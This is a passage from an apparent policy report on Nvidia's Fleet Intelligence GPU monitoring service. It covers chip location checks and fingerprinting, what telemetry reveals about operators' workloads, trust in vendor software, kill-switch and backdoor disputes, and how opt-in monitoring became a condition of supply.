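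Determined and well-funded opponents could still attack several parts of the system, including the network path, the landmarks and the chip's key. The key is a particular concern because a smuggler has physical access to the chip. Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia's confidential-computing features, on which attestation depends, were not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks.

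As an alternative, Tee and Happel propose recognizing the chip itself. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between GPUs of the same model, and software can detect them. In their test, many processors inside a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and serves as the chip's fingerprint. The verifier also sends a random number that changes the conditions of the race, so an old result can't be reused.

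Tee and Happel tested this fingerprinting method on 24 H200s in 480 runs. They used most of the runs to register the chips and the rest to check whether the software could recognize them. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. A test of 24 chips can't show whether fingerprints would remain distinct among millions, or stay the same as chips age and heat up.

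Variation in running time could also make the chip hard to locate. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds. Under the formula above, that corresponds to 2,900 kilometers, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Unless the running time becomes extremely regular, a fingerprint could show which chip answered but not narrow down its location usefully.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the delay method as highly effective despite such weaknesses, because a check can be useful even if it can be evaded. They would use it continuously as a first line of detection and reserve inspections for high-risk exports and suspicious results.

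### What the verifier learns at each step

| Step | What the verifier receives | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A certificate and a signature | Which chip answered |
| Attestation | Signed firmware measurements | Whether the chip's firmware is a version Nvidia recognizes |
| Delay to one landmark | One response time | How far away the chip could be |
| Delays to several landmarks | Several response times | The approximate area |
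| Repeated checks | A dated series of results | Whether the chip may have moved or has stopped answering |
| Comparison with a registry | The buyer and the approved site | Whether the chip is where the paperwork says |

Each step reveals little about the operator's business, but the chip's permanent identity links them all. IAPS compares this kind of check to the unique number that every mobile phone transmits when it joins a network, which lets the network refuse stolen phones. Like that number, a GPU's identity stays the same when the device changes hands, so someone with access to several databases could connect a chip's sale, location checks, repairs and resale. Bloomberg did something similar by hand when it traced the Shanghai rack to its manufacturer.

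Changing or hiding the stored number might not stop others from recognizing a chip. Tee and Happel rented their GPUs through a commercial cloud service, which suggests that an ordinary tenant could fingerprint the hardware and recognize it later.

Location results also reveal more when a verifier combines them. IAPS suggests that regulators could use location data to detect large clusters of active chips and roughly estimate the size of the model in training. It says its methods would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring" because owners would use them to make claims about their own chips. The owner does have to cooperate with each check, but has little choice if a supplier makes cooperation a condition of sale.

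### The minimum a location check needs

A location check requires a known landmark, a reliable clock, and a fresh answer that only the right chip could have signed. The firmware measurement helps show that nobody has altered the software that handles the request. Power draw, temperature, memory use and utilization don't help, because a busy chip in Johor looks much like a busy chip in Shenzhen, and an idle chip can answer a location check as well as a busy one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* states that location verification "only requires that a device can reliably attest to its own identity".

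Fleet Intelligence sends far more than this by default. According to CafeF's summary of a report in The Register, the chip signs a single package of power, temperature, configuration and network delay data and sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia's own account mentions a signature only for the integrity measurements. The agent has separate settings for attestation and performance data, so an operator could in theory turn off the performance data and still prove its chips' identity, if Nvidia allowed it. Avellar and Grunewald describe delay checks as "Not Invasive", which fits such a stripped-down version much better than the full service.

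The verifier could also check less often or check fewer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND study, proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Sampling works well against large-scale diversion. If 5% of an operator's chips were missing, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

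The chip's answer can also be less detailed. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended software that would let an owner prove only that a chip is not in China (CNAS (2025)). The chip could contact landmarks itself, possibly without identifying itself to them, calculate its own position, and report only that it was in a permitted area. The verifier would learn less but would have to trust the chip's calculation, so the chip would need stronger protection against tampering than today's models have.

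Customers may also want location checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that proof of a chip's location could help cloud users confirm that their data is being processed in accordance with local law. A bank that has to keep its records in Malaysia currently depends largely on its provider's word. A signed answer from the right chip, timed by a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur, would give the bank some independent evidence.

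## What the data reveals about customers and their work

An observer can learn a lot about a business from the readings a monitoring agent collects, even though they don't include code, prompts or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In the same way, a factory's electricity bills show whether it runs a night shift. Anyone who can read a fleet's data can count its chips almost exactly and estimate how much computing they do. Researchers can often also tell whether a chip is training a model, though so far they have done this mostly in the laboratory.

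### Capacity, purchases and expansion

Inventory data is the easiest to interpret. According to Nvidia's *data collection rationale*, the Fleet Intelligence agent collects each GPU's serial number for warranty claims, returns and inventory systems. The first appearance of a serial number also reveals a purchase.

Suppose a cloud company in Johor runs 4,000 H200s and enrolls 2,000 Blackwell GPUs over two months. An observer would learn how fast the company is growing, which generation it is moving to and roughly what it spent. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) gives a range of $30,000 to $40,000 per Blackwell GPU, so the new chips would have cost $60 million to $80 million. Nvidia's sales records may not show this, since many operators buy through intermediaries.

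A customer's plans are harder to infer from the data than its purchases. For example, a new site with a few servers may be about to fill up, or it may be a test installation.

If most operators in a country enroll, Nvidia could also combine their inventories to estimate much of that country's AI computing capacity, perhaps more accurately than the government could.

### Demand and idle stock

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a dashboard that charts the use of a whole fleet over time. The data is kept for a year by default, which would be long enough to show whether an operator is winning customers. A neocloud with half its chips idle for months probably needs to cut its prices, and a supplier or investor who knew this would have an advantage in negotiations.

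Changes in load over time also reveal something about the work. A large training run can keep thousands of chips busy at a steady level for weeks. A chatbot's load usually follows its users' waking hours, which hints at their time zone. If a large group of chips goes idle after two months of steady work, a training run may have ended and a new model may be coming.

However, a chip may be idle even though a customer has reserved it. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored 319 GPUs in a university cluster for ten days in the fall of 2024. The cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. An observer could have mistaken this for spare capacity, even though the median job that needed several GPUs waited two days for them. Users had reserved whole chips and then barely used them. Half of the single-GPU jobs averaged less than 5% of the chip's processing units.

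### Estimating the size of a training run

An observer can estimate how much arithmetic a training run involved from four numbers:

total operations = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time in seconds

Take 8,192 H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If they run for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds) at 40% of peak, the total is:

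8,192 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The inventory lists the number of chips and their model, which the observer can use to look up their peak speed. The utilization graphs show the dates. Only the share of peak speed that the chips reach is hard to obtain.

Governments have used such totals as legal thresholds. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, as Rahman and Tajdari note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). The run in the example is about a twelfth of that size, and the same cluster would need almost a year to reach the threshold.

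A competitor might be more interested in the model itself. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Dividing 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations by six gives 1.4 × 10²⁴, the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model of 100 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens would give that product, but so would one of 400 billion trained on 3.5 trillion, so the competitor couldn't determine the model's size from the total alone.

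The observer must also establish that all 8,192 chips were working on the same model, since two runs of half the size would give the same total. Chips training one model together exchange results constantly. In the multi-GPU jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues examined, this traffic came in regular bursts. Readings once a minute would miss most of the bursts, but they could show thousands of chips starting and stopping together.

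### Why a busy chip may be doing little arithmetic

The standard utilization counter measures how much of the time a GPU is running any program, not how much of the chip the program uses. Nvidia's A100, for example, has 108 processing units called streaming multiprocessors. Sheinberg and colleagues point out that a job that uses only one of them can register as 100% utilization.

In the example above, an observer who mistook this counter for the share of peak speed would take a reading of 100% to mean 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the true number.

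AI developers usually measure efficiency by model FLOPs utilization, which *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) defines as the fraction of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that the model's computation uses. Calculating it requires knowing the model's design, how much text it processes at once and how fast it is running, which an outsider rarely knows.

Other counters on the chip give an outsider a better estimate. One measures how often the multiprocessors have work assigned to them, though they may spend that time waiting for data. A better one measures how often the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are active. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large AI model. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) combines tensor-core activity with the chip's clock speed to estimate the share of peak performance without access to the application. In a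 simple version of the calculation, if the tensor cores are active 45% of the time and the chip runs at 90% of its rated clock speed, the estimate is 0.45 × 0.90, or about 40%.

This estimate can be higher than model FLOPs utilization because it includes arithmetic that the software repeats to save memory. It also depends on choosing the right peak speed, because an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit.

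Fleet Intelligence collects both tensor-core activity and clock speed. An operator can withhold the tensor-core reading by excluding the agent's profiling component, as the sample settings in Nvidia's documentation do. The observer could then use a counter that records the GPU's total energy use since its driver was last reloaded. Two readings a month apart would give the average power over that month, if nobody reloaded the driver in between. Average power is only a rough guide to how much arithmetic the GPU did, but reporting less often wouldn't hide it and would mainly obscure how the work varied over time.

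### Telling one kind of work from another

Different programs use different parts of a chip, so many of the readings Nvidia collects to help operators tune performance are also clues to the type of work, though they are seldom conclusive.

| Reading | What it suggests | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| High 64-bit arithmetic | Scientific simulation | The simulation may be producing data for an AI model |
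| High integer tensor-core activity | Answering users with a compressed model | Many services use other number formats |
| High 16-bit tensor-core activity | An AI model at work | Both training and answering users produce it |
| Busy video decoder | Video processing | The videos may be training data |
| Heavy traffic between GPUs | One job spread over several chips | Large models need several chips to answer users, too |
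| Full memory but little activity | A loaded model waiting for requests | The job may have stalled |

Software can combine weak clues like these. An early public test was Tang, Chen and colleagues' *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), which aimed to help computing centers schedule jobs better. The researchers labeled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 neural network designs, mostly for images. They then took a 60-second sample from each GPU, with seven readings, such as power, temperature and memory use, recorded about nine times a second.

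The most accurate method summarized how the seven readings varied together and passed that summary to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer. It identified the right design out of 26 in 93% of recordings from the middle of a job, compared with about 4% for random guessing. In the first minute of a job, the best result was 83%, perhaps because different programs load their data in similar ways.

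These figures may be too favorable. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues don't mention keeping all the recordings from one job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If a job's recordings were in both sets, a classifier trained on some of them would more easily recognize the rest.

Regulators care more about whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference, and recent studies have examined this question. In inference, data passes through the model once, from input to output, in what is called a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy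 as running the model on it.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their random forest correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second stretches as training or not training, even though training was disguised as other work in some runs. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy stayed above 99% on ordinary runs. Fleet Intelligence also collects all nine readings.

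A classifier that is 98% accurate can still raise many false alarms. The classifier caught 98.9% of the training stretches but also flagged 3.1% of the others. If a tenth of a data center's activity were training, 1,000 stretches would produce about 99 correct alarms and 28 false ones. Checking a chip repeatedly would help, but not if the classifier misclassified the same program each time.

Power consumption alone may reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't seen before. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because the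 chip does less arithmetic during that step and its power draw changes recognizably.

The sensor doesn't rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install it in the data center. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, found that delays in computation and memory access also reveal patterns of use, without depending on the vendor's counters. An operator that switched off every Nvidia counter might therefore still leave some clues about how its chips are used.

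### From the laboratory to a working data center

The obvious difference between these experiments and Fleet Intelligence is how often they collect data. At its default of one export a minute, the agent would need half an hour to gather as many values as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gets in 30 seconds, and it would miss changes that last only a few seconds. Rahman and Tajdari generally sampled about once a second and left other rates to future work. Gargiulo and Kulp's results barely changed when they kept only one value in 256, but that still left about 39,000 values a second.

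Minute-by-minute data probably reveals less about the type of work. It may still be unsafe, because days of readings could show patterns that a 30-second recording can't. Operators can also shorten the interval to a second, and Sheinberg and colleagues got readings from DCGM ten times a second, using about 1% of one processor core on a server with four GPUs.

Real clusters are also more complicated than the test setups. Rahman and Tajdari tested single servers with up to eight GPUs and left out some common work, such as serving many users at once. They expect training across many servers to remain recognizable because it requires so much communication, but they haven't tested this. The university cluster ran 7,399 jobs for 150 people in ten days. About 14% of the jobs lasted less than a minute and never used the GPU. If two jobs share a chip, its power reading covers both. Sharing is less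 of a problem for detecting large training runs, since operators usually reserve whole GPUs for them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones, so a training run can look like inference much of the time.

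No classifier in these studies identifies what a model is for, and similar models trained on similar chips could produce nearly identical readings.

### Operators and tenants

Monitoring data exposes how much hardware an operator has, how much of it is idle and how often it breaks. It also exposes when the operator's tenants train models, how large those models might be and how much the tenants rely on them afterward. The operator knows it installed the monitoring agent, but its tenants may never have heard of it.

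Nvidia's list of fields doesn't include the names of tenants or their jobs. The only field about containers is the version of the software that manages them. Nvidia would need other information to connect a reading to a tenant, but that information may not be hard to find. If a start-up announces that it has rented an entire cluster in Johor, Nvidia could attribute the cluster's readings to that start-up. Operators can also attach their own tags to servers in the Fleet Intelligence dashboard, and an operator that used customers' names as tags would give Nvidia those names.

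On a shared cluster, records from the scheduler, the software that decides which job gets which GPU, can link telemetry to individual jobs. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, a 2026 study that acknowledges users' privacy concerns, matched the two at a large academic cluster to assign each second of GPU use to a job. Similarly, Run:ai, Nvidia's software for sharing GPUs, automatically groups performance readings by workload, according to Nvidia's *gpu profiling metrics* page. An operator may need scheduler records for billing. An investigator who obtained them along with the telemetry would learn far more than from either alone.

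Nvidia expects operators to link energy data to customers or their workloads. One reason it gives for collecting the energy counter is to show "which workloads or tenants consume the most power over time".

Small tenants are easier to identify than large ones. In the university data, the psychology department submitted only 28 jobs in ten days, so a colleague could probably guess who was behind some of them. Machine records that reveal a person's work may fall under personal-data law.

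A tenant has few ways to protect itself. It could ask its provider to exclude the profiling component, use neutral tags and keep scheduler records away from Nvidia. But a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next delivery may be reluctant to withhold anything, and a small tenant has little influence over either company.

### A supplier that also competes

Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, which it says has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It has also invested in neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Lambda. A cloud company that competes with these businesses and uses Fleet Intelligence would send details of its operations to a company with a financial interest in its rivals.

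The data could show Nvidia which neoclouds were running out of capacity before it set prices or decided where to invest. When supplies are short, Nvidia could also favor customers that keep their chips busy. Tom's Hardware reported that official cloud partners already get preferred access to its chips. The agent also records the maker and model of each server's main processor, and the example on Nvidia's list is from AMD. Nvidia sells such processors too, so it could use these records to find sales prospects.

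This concern rests on Nvidia's incentives rather than on any known misuse. Lambda and another cloud company, Iren, tried the service early and gave Nvidia feedback, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. Their participation shows that some operators find the exchange worthwhile. But Nvidia is an investor in Lambda, so Lambda's example may not reassure its competitors.

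Nvidia justifies collecting the data as a way to improve reliability. When it announced the software, it said the service would spot errors and "identify failing parts early". This is a real benefit, especially for large training runs, where one faulty chip can interrupt thousands of others. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 would have four or five failures a day. Staff who see a rising number of corrected memory errors or faults on the links between chips may be able to replace a part before it stops the job. Tenants then lose less of the computing time they have paid for.

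Reliability is a good reason to collect error counts, temperatures and clock speeds, but a weaker one to collect data on the kind of arithmetic a chip is doing. Nvidia justifies collecting that data mainly as an aid to performance tuning, which an operator can do without sending the readings to its supplier.

Health monitoring does not have to go through Nvidia either. Google's cloud monitoring agent can collect readings from DCGM, every 60 seconds by default, according to Google Cloud's *NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* page. But Google also rents out AI computing and designs its own AI chips, so a neocloud that switched to Google's agent would be sending its readings to another potential competitor. It could avoid sending them to either company by keeping them on its own servers.

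## Whether customers can trust the vendor's software

An operator that accepts what telemetry reveals about its business still has to decide whether the software does only what Nvidia claims. Nvidia says its monitoring agent is open source and only reads data. It also says its GPUs have no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (ways to disable a system remotely). These claims concern different pieces of software, and customers can check some of them far more thoroughly than others.

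### What a customer can inspect

According to Nvidia's architecture page, readings pass from the driver through a management library called NVML to DCGM. The agent can pass on only what it receives from these layers, so inspecting its code doesn't show whether the readings are true.

| Part | What a customer can inspect | What it has to take on faith |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The source code and sample output | That the ready-made package matches the published code |
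| Libraries | The open-source part of DCGM | The closed part of DCGM, and NVML |
| Driver | The part that runs in the core of the operating system | The rest of the driver |
| Firmware | Whether it matches a version Nvidia recognizes | What that version does |
| Updates | Each new version, before installing it | That nobody has tampered with Nvidia's build systems |
| Cloud service | The customer's own dashboard and reports | Who reads, copies or combines the stored data |

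The agent is the easiest layer to check. Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026) is under the Apache 2.0 license, so anyone can read, change and redistribute the code. A customer that doubts whether the ready-made package matches the code can follow Nvidia's *Development* page to compile its own copy. The customer can then compare the code with the files the agent writes in offline mode, which gives good evidence of what the agent sends.

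Letting customers build the software themselves also helps a dishonest operator falsify its reports. Nvidia could accept data only from copies it had built itself, but customers would then lose their best protection against a package that doesn't match the published code.

The libraries are only partly open source. Nvidia listed DCGM among its open-source tools in its post on the general release, but its *RPM Installation* page requires a DCGM package with "proprietary" in its name. According to Nvidia's *Install DCGM* page, such packages contain the functions that the open-source project leaves out. A customer who runs the agent as Nvidia prescribes therefore has to run some closed code underneath it.

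Nvidia also publishes the source code of the driver's kernel modules, which run in the core of the operating system. Customers can compile these themselves, but they have to get the same version of the rest of the driver from Nvidia's installer. Blackwell servers that connect their GPUs through Nvidia's NVSwitch chips need the open version of the modules, so their operators can inspect more of the driver than some operators of older servers can.

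The firmware is harder to judge, because Nvidia supplies it as finished machine code. Attestation would expose tampering by a smuggler or a dishonest reseller, but not a function that Nvidia put there itself, because Nvidia also supplies the expected values that the firmware is checked against. Outside experts can reverse-engineer the firmware to look for hidden functions, but they could miss one, so finding nothing would not prove that there are none.

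A customer has some protection against firmware it can't read. A GPU normally reaches the internet only through the server it's installed in, so an operator can watch that traffic and block any connection it doesn't recognize. This would stop a hidden function that waits for a remote command, but not one that acts on a preset date.

### Administrator rights and security flaws

Nvidia's instructions have operators install and start the agent as root, the administrator account that can read any file and stop any program on a Linux server. Monitoring tools often need such access to read hardware sensors. The agent's code is "read-only", but the operating system does not enforce that limit, so an attacker who took over the agent could do much more than read temperatures. Under Kubernetes, the agent runs in a container and can access only the folders and devices that the installation makes available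 to it, which may limit the damage.

The default settings are fairly cautious. The agent answers requests only from the server it runs on, and only from the account that owns it. Nvidia also recommends storing the enrollment token in a file, because other users of the server could see a token typed into a command.

Operators can loosen these settings. If they open the agent to the local network, it sends its readings unencrypted. The sample Kubernetes settings on Nvidia's configuration page make the agent listen on every network address the machine has. An operator that used them without a firewall could expose its hardware to strangers, much as China Telecom did with its B300s.

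According to Nvidia's release notes, version 1.2 blocked access to the agent from outside its Kubernetes pod (the unit that contains it) and restricted the agent's files to their owner. It also corrected several of the HTTPS checks that protect encrypted web connections, but Nvidia doesn't explain what was wrong with them. If the agent had failed to confirm which server it was connecting to, an attacker who redirected its traffic might have collected telemetry or a token.

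Customers got access to the service's programming interface in version 1.2, but Nvidia didn't add a web firewall or basic rate limits until version 1.6. The release notes contain no severity ratings and no information about whether anyone exploited the flaws. The repairs show that Nvidia maintains the product, but also that it released the service without some fairly basic protections.

### Updates

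A customer that has checked one version of the agent still knows little about the next. Under Nvidia's instructions, the operator installs each new version, and the dashboard shows when one is available. During installation, the package manager automatically fetches the required libraries from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Helm Installation* page, which covers Kubernetes, also describes how an operator can load the agent from its own storage, which allows the operator's security staff to examine a version before any server runs it.

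Staff also need to know where to get the genuine software. The Helm page directs them to a GitHub account called "dsx-ai-factory", but the example on the configuration page uses one called "nvidia". Nvidia has probably just moved the files, but because the software gets administrator rights, the documentation should make clear which address to trust.

Attackers who break into a software supplier can use its trusted updates to attack its customers. In 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers then broke into a much smaller number of networks that interested them, including those of US government departments. Orion, like Nvidia's agent, was a monitoring tool with extensive access. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, including certificates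 for signing software, and criminals used the certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia programs.

Careful review reduces this risk but delays fixes. An operator that spent a month reviewing version 1.2 before installing it would have run the faulty HTTPS checks for a month longer.

### From reading to switching off

When Nvidia announced the software, it said the program "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations". In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded that Nvidia could see its chips in a forbidden place but had no technical way to deactivate them.

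A remote off switch needs something that can stop the chip, a way to trigger it, and a way to prevent the owner from removing it. The agent lacks the last of these, since an operator can delete it with one command, and Nvidia's instructions give no indication that the GPU would then stop working.

Critics worry that Nvidia or the US government could add features later, such as an off switch. This could work without a stop command if, for example, the firmware required a new signed permission every month and shut the chip down when none arrived. It would need a way to identify each chip, regular contact with a server, and a record of where the chip should be. A monitoring service already provides much of this, so the main addition would be firmware that enforces the permission.

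In May 2025, US congressman Bill Foster, a Democrat, told Reuters that he planned a bill on chip smuggling. It would direct regulators to write rules both for tracking chips and for keeping unlicensed ones from starting up.

Monitoring doesn't automatically lead to an off switch. Someone would have to write the firmware and persuade or force customers to install it, and Nvidia would risk losing foreign buyers who feared that the US government could shut down their data centers. A government determined to have an off switch could also demand one without any telemetry. But monitoring makes an off switch easier to introduce, and it would help whoever controlled the switch choose which chips to turn off.

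### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia and told it to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited Chinese cybersecurity and data laws. The H20 was a weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government had blocked its sale in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July.

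The regulator's public statement gave two reasons for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator published no code, test results or record of an H20 sending data to an outside party.

This evidence was weak because lawmakers had asked for a function they believed the chips lacked, and a technology can be mature without being in a particular product. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, and Fleet Intelligence still doesn't offer attestation for that generation.

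Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a secret way into a chip can't be reserved for well-meaning officials, because hackers and hostile states will look for it too. He wrote that companies should fix weaknesses rather than deliberately create them.

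Nvidia couldn't prove its denial either, since much of the relevant code is closed. It could let Chinese experts examine the firmware, but they would also learn trade secrets and perhaps find flaws they could exploit elsewhere.

The dispute soon affected sales. A social media account linked to Chinese state television called the H20 unsafe, and officials discouraged companies from buying it, especially for government work. Later in August, Nvidia reportedly asked suppliers to pause H20 production. Security was probably not China's only motive, because it also wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

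In December, President Trump said he would allow exports of the more powerful H200 to China. TRT World reported that analysts doubted whether Chinese authorities would let companies buy it. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began considering H200 license applications case by case. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that the chip was not permitted, but later that month Beijing reportedly approved purchases by several large technology companies. The approvals suggest that Beijing does not believe every Nvidia chip contains a working backdoor, but it may have thought the risk acceptable for commercial buyers and not for ministries.

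Nvidia's monitoring requirement of November 2026 weakens the part of the company's defense that relied on customers being free to decline. In his post, Reber had rejected comparisons between a kill switch and smartphone features such as "find my phone", because the phone's owner chooses and controls those. Nvidia had likewise described its monitoring software as an opt-in service. The software is no longer optional for neoclouds outside the United States, though according to TechRadar, Nvidia hasn't disclosed what would happen to one that refused. The requirement isn't evidence of a backdoor, since both the requirement and the agent's code are public.

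### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Every chip had its own key, and the government split a copy of each key between two agencies. With legal authorization, investigators could obtain both halves and decrypt a suspect's calls.

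To make this possible, the phone sent an extra block of data with each call. The block contained the chip's serial number and the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. A 16-bit checksum was meant to show that the block was genuine, and the receiving phone wouldn't decrypt the call without a valid one. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which a computer could do quickly because there were only 65,536 possible checksums. The user could then make strongly encrypted calls that the police couldn't unlock. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

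Reber presented Clipper as proof that built-in government access creates weaknesses that attackers can exploit. That is a good argument against a kill switch, because anyone who stole its keys could disable thousands of data centers, just as a thief with both halves of the Clipper keys could have listened to private calls. Blaze's attack, however, let users escape surveillance rather than letting outsiders listen in. That is closer to what a smuggler would do to a location check.

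The comparison also fits location checks less well, because Clipper gave the government access to what people said, while a chip that signs a random number to prove its identity doesn't give anyone access to its owner's data or control over its work. The Clipper case still suggests two questions about any monitoring system: who holds the keys, and how easily can a dishonest user fake a valid answer?

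### Trackers hidden in shipments

Governments can track hardware without the chip maker's help, as US authorities did by hiding trackers in server shipments. Reuters reported the practice in August 2025, citing people in the supply chain who said the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and the servers.

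The tactic is decades old, and smugglers know about it. Reuters' sources had seen images of resellers removing the trackers, some as big as a smartphone. Nvidia responded that it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products. This doesn't contradict the report, which attributed the trackers to the authorities, not to Nvidia.

A tracker hidden inside a server's case is troubling for an honest customer because it has its own power supply and radio, so examining Nvidia's code would not reveal it. It reveals much less than telemetry does, since it shows where the server is but nothing about what the chips are doing. Unlike the monitoring agent, though, it gives the owner no notice and no settings to adjust. Buyers who learn of such devices may be less willing to believe other assurances about American hardware, including true ones.

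### Whether every added channel weakens security

Many security engineers object to built-in monitoring even if they trust the company behind it. Every channel out of a data center needs code, credentials and a network connection, and any of these can fail. The repairs in version 1.2 are a modest example, since they were all to software that an unmonitored server wouldn't have needed. The problem is worst for sites with no internet connection, such as some government facilities, because a live check would require them to create one.

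Supporters of location checks reply that the chips already contain what the checks need. According to TRT World, Nvidia's location feature relies on the confidential-computing functions of its latest GPUs. Security specialists told the outlet that such checks can work without compromising the chip or the customer's confidentiality. On this view, a location check is a new use of an existing key and doesn't create a new way to access the chip.

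The reply is convincing for the chip but less so for the data center. Avellar and Grunewald's budget for location checks includes money for developing firmware, so the existing functions probably don't cover everything. The check also needs a network connection, and the added risk depends mostly on how much the channel can carry. A program that accepts a random number and returns a signature has little code to attack, and an engineer could read all of it in a day. The Fleet Intelligence agent monitors 23 components, runs as root and depends on closed libraries. An operator can limit the agent's exposure by allowing it to connect only to Nvidia's published addresses, but this doesn't make the agent simpler.

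### One store for many operators

Fleet Intelligence keeps the records of competing companies in one service. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 12,500 servers if each holds eight, and the November requirement will add more. A thief who copied the inventory would get a list of AI data centers with their locations, network addresses, chip counts and software versions. Spies could use it to estimate a country's computing capacity, and criminals could use it to choose targets.

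The service also compares each server with Nvidia's database of known security flaws. Operators can use the results to decide which machines to repair first, but an attacker who obtained them could see which machines were still unrepaired. The attacker would still have to get into the operator's network, because the records don't give control of the servers.

Nvidia can probably protect data better than a small neocloud can, so a central store isn't necessarily more likely to leak than any single operator's records. Suppose that 50 operators each have a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, while Nvidia's chance is 0.5%. On average, leaks from the operators' own systems would expose one operator a year. A central store wouldn't reduce that risk, because operators would still need their own records, and it would expose an average of 0.25 more operators a year. That increase is fairly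 small, but a leak from the central store could expose all 50 operators in the same year, which would almost never happen without it.

An attacker who stole a key with full access could get data on an operator's entire fleet without breaking into Nvidia, because customers have been able to download all their data through the programming interface since version 1.6. Nvidia lets operators choose from three levels of access for each key, and a stolen key would expose less if the operator had given it a lower level.

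An attacker who took over the service could also do harm even if the software had no off switch. The service sends alerts and recommends repairs, and operators can have the alerts sent automatically to other software. If an operator had set that software to take faulty servers out of use, a flood of false alerts could shut down much of a healthy data center. This could happen even though the agent is read-only, because the operator's own software would act on the alerts. Requiring a person to approve large shutdowns would prevent most of this harm.

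Customers may not have a clear right to be warned after a leak. Nvidia's data processing addendum defines a security incident as a breach that affects "Customer Data". If that term excludes automatically collected telemetry, the theft of a year's worth of telemetry might not count as an incident, even if it exposed every operator in the service.

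## How voluntary monitoring became a condition of supply

For most of Fleet Intelligence's first year, an operator worried about these risks could leave the agent off its servers. In November 2026, Nvidia took that choice away from many foreign customers in two steps. That month, the US government also made chip sellers and data centers responsible for finding out who uses exported chips, as well as where the chips are.

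### From opt-in to required

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, in a blog post whose title began with "Opt-In". At the general release in May 2026, it published the agent's source code so that operators could audit the data, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Martin notes that Nvidia's post at the time offered customers a view of their whole fleet, health monitoring and integrity checks; it did not list catching smugglers as a selling point.

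Nvidia set the first condition in early November. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, who get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Other companies could still decline, and Nvidia hadn't clarified whether existing partners would have to enroll or whether the condition would extend beyond the region. Nvidia had also reportedly removed half the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers.

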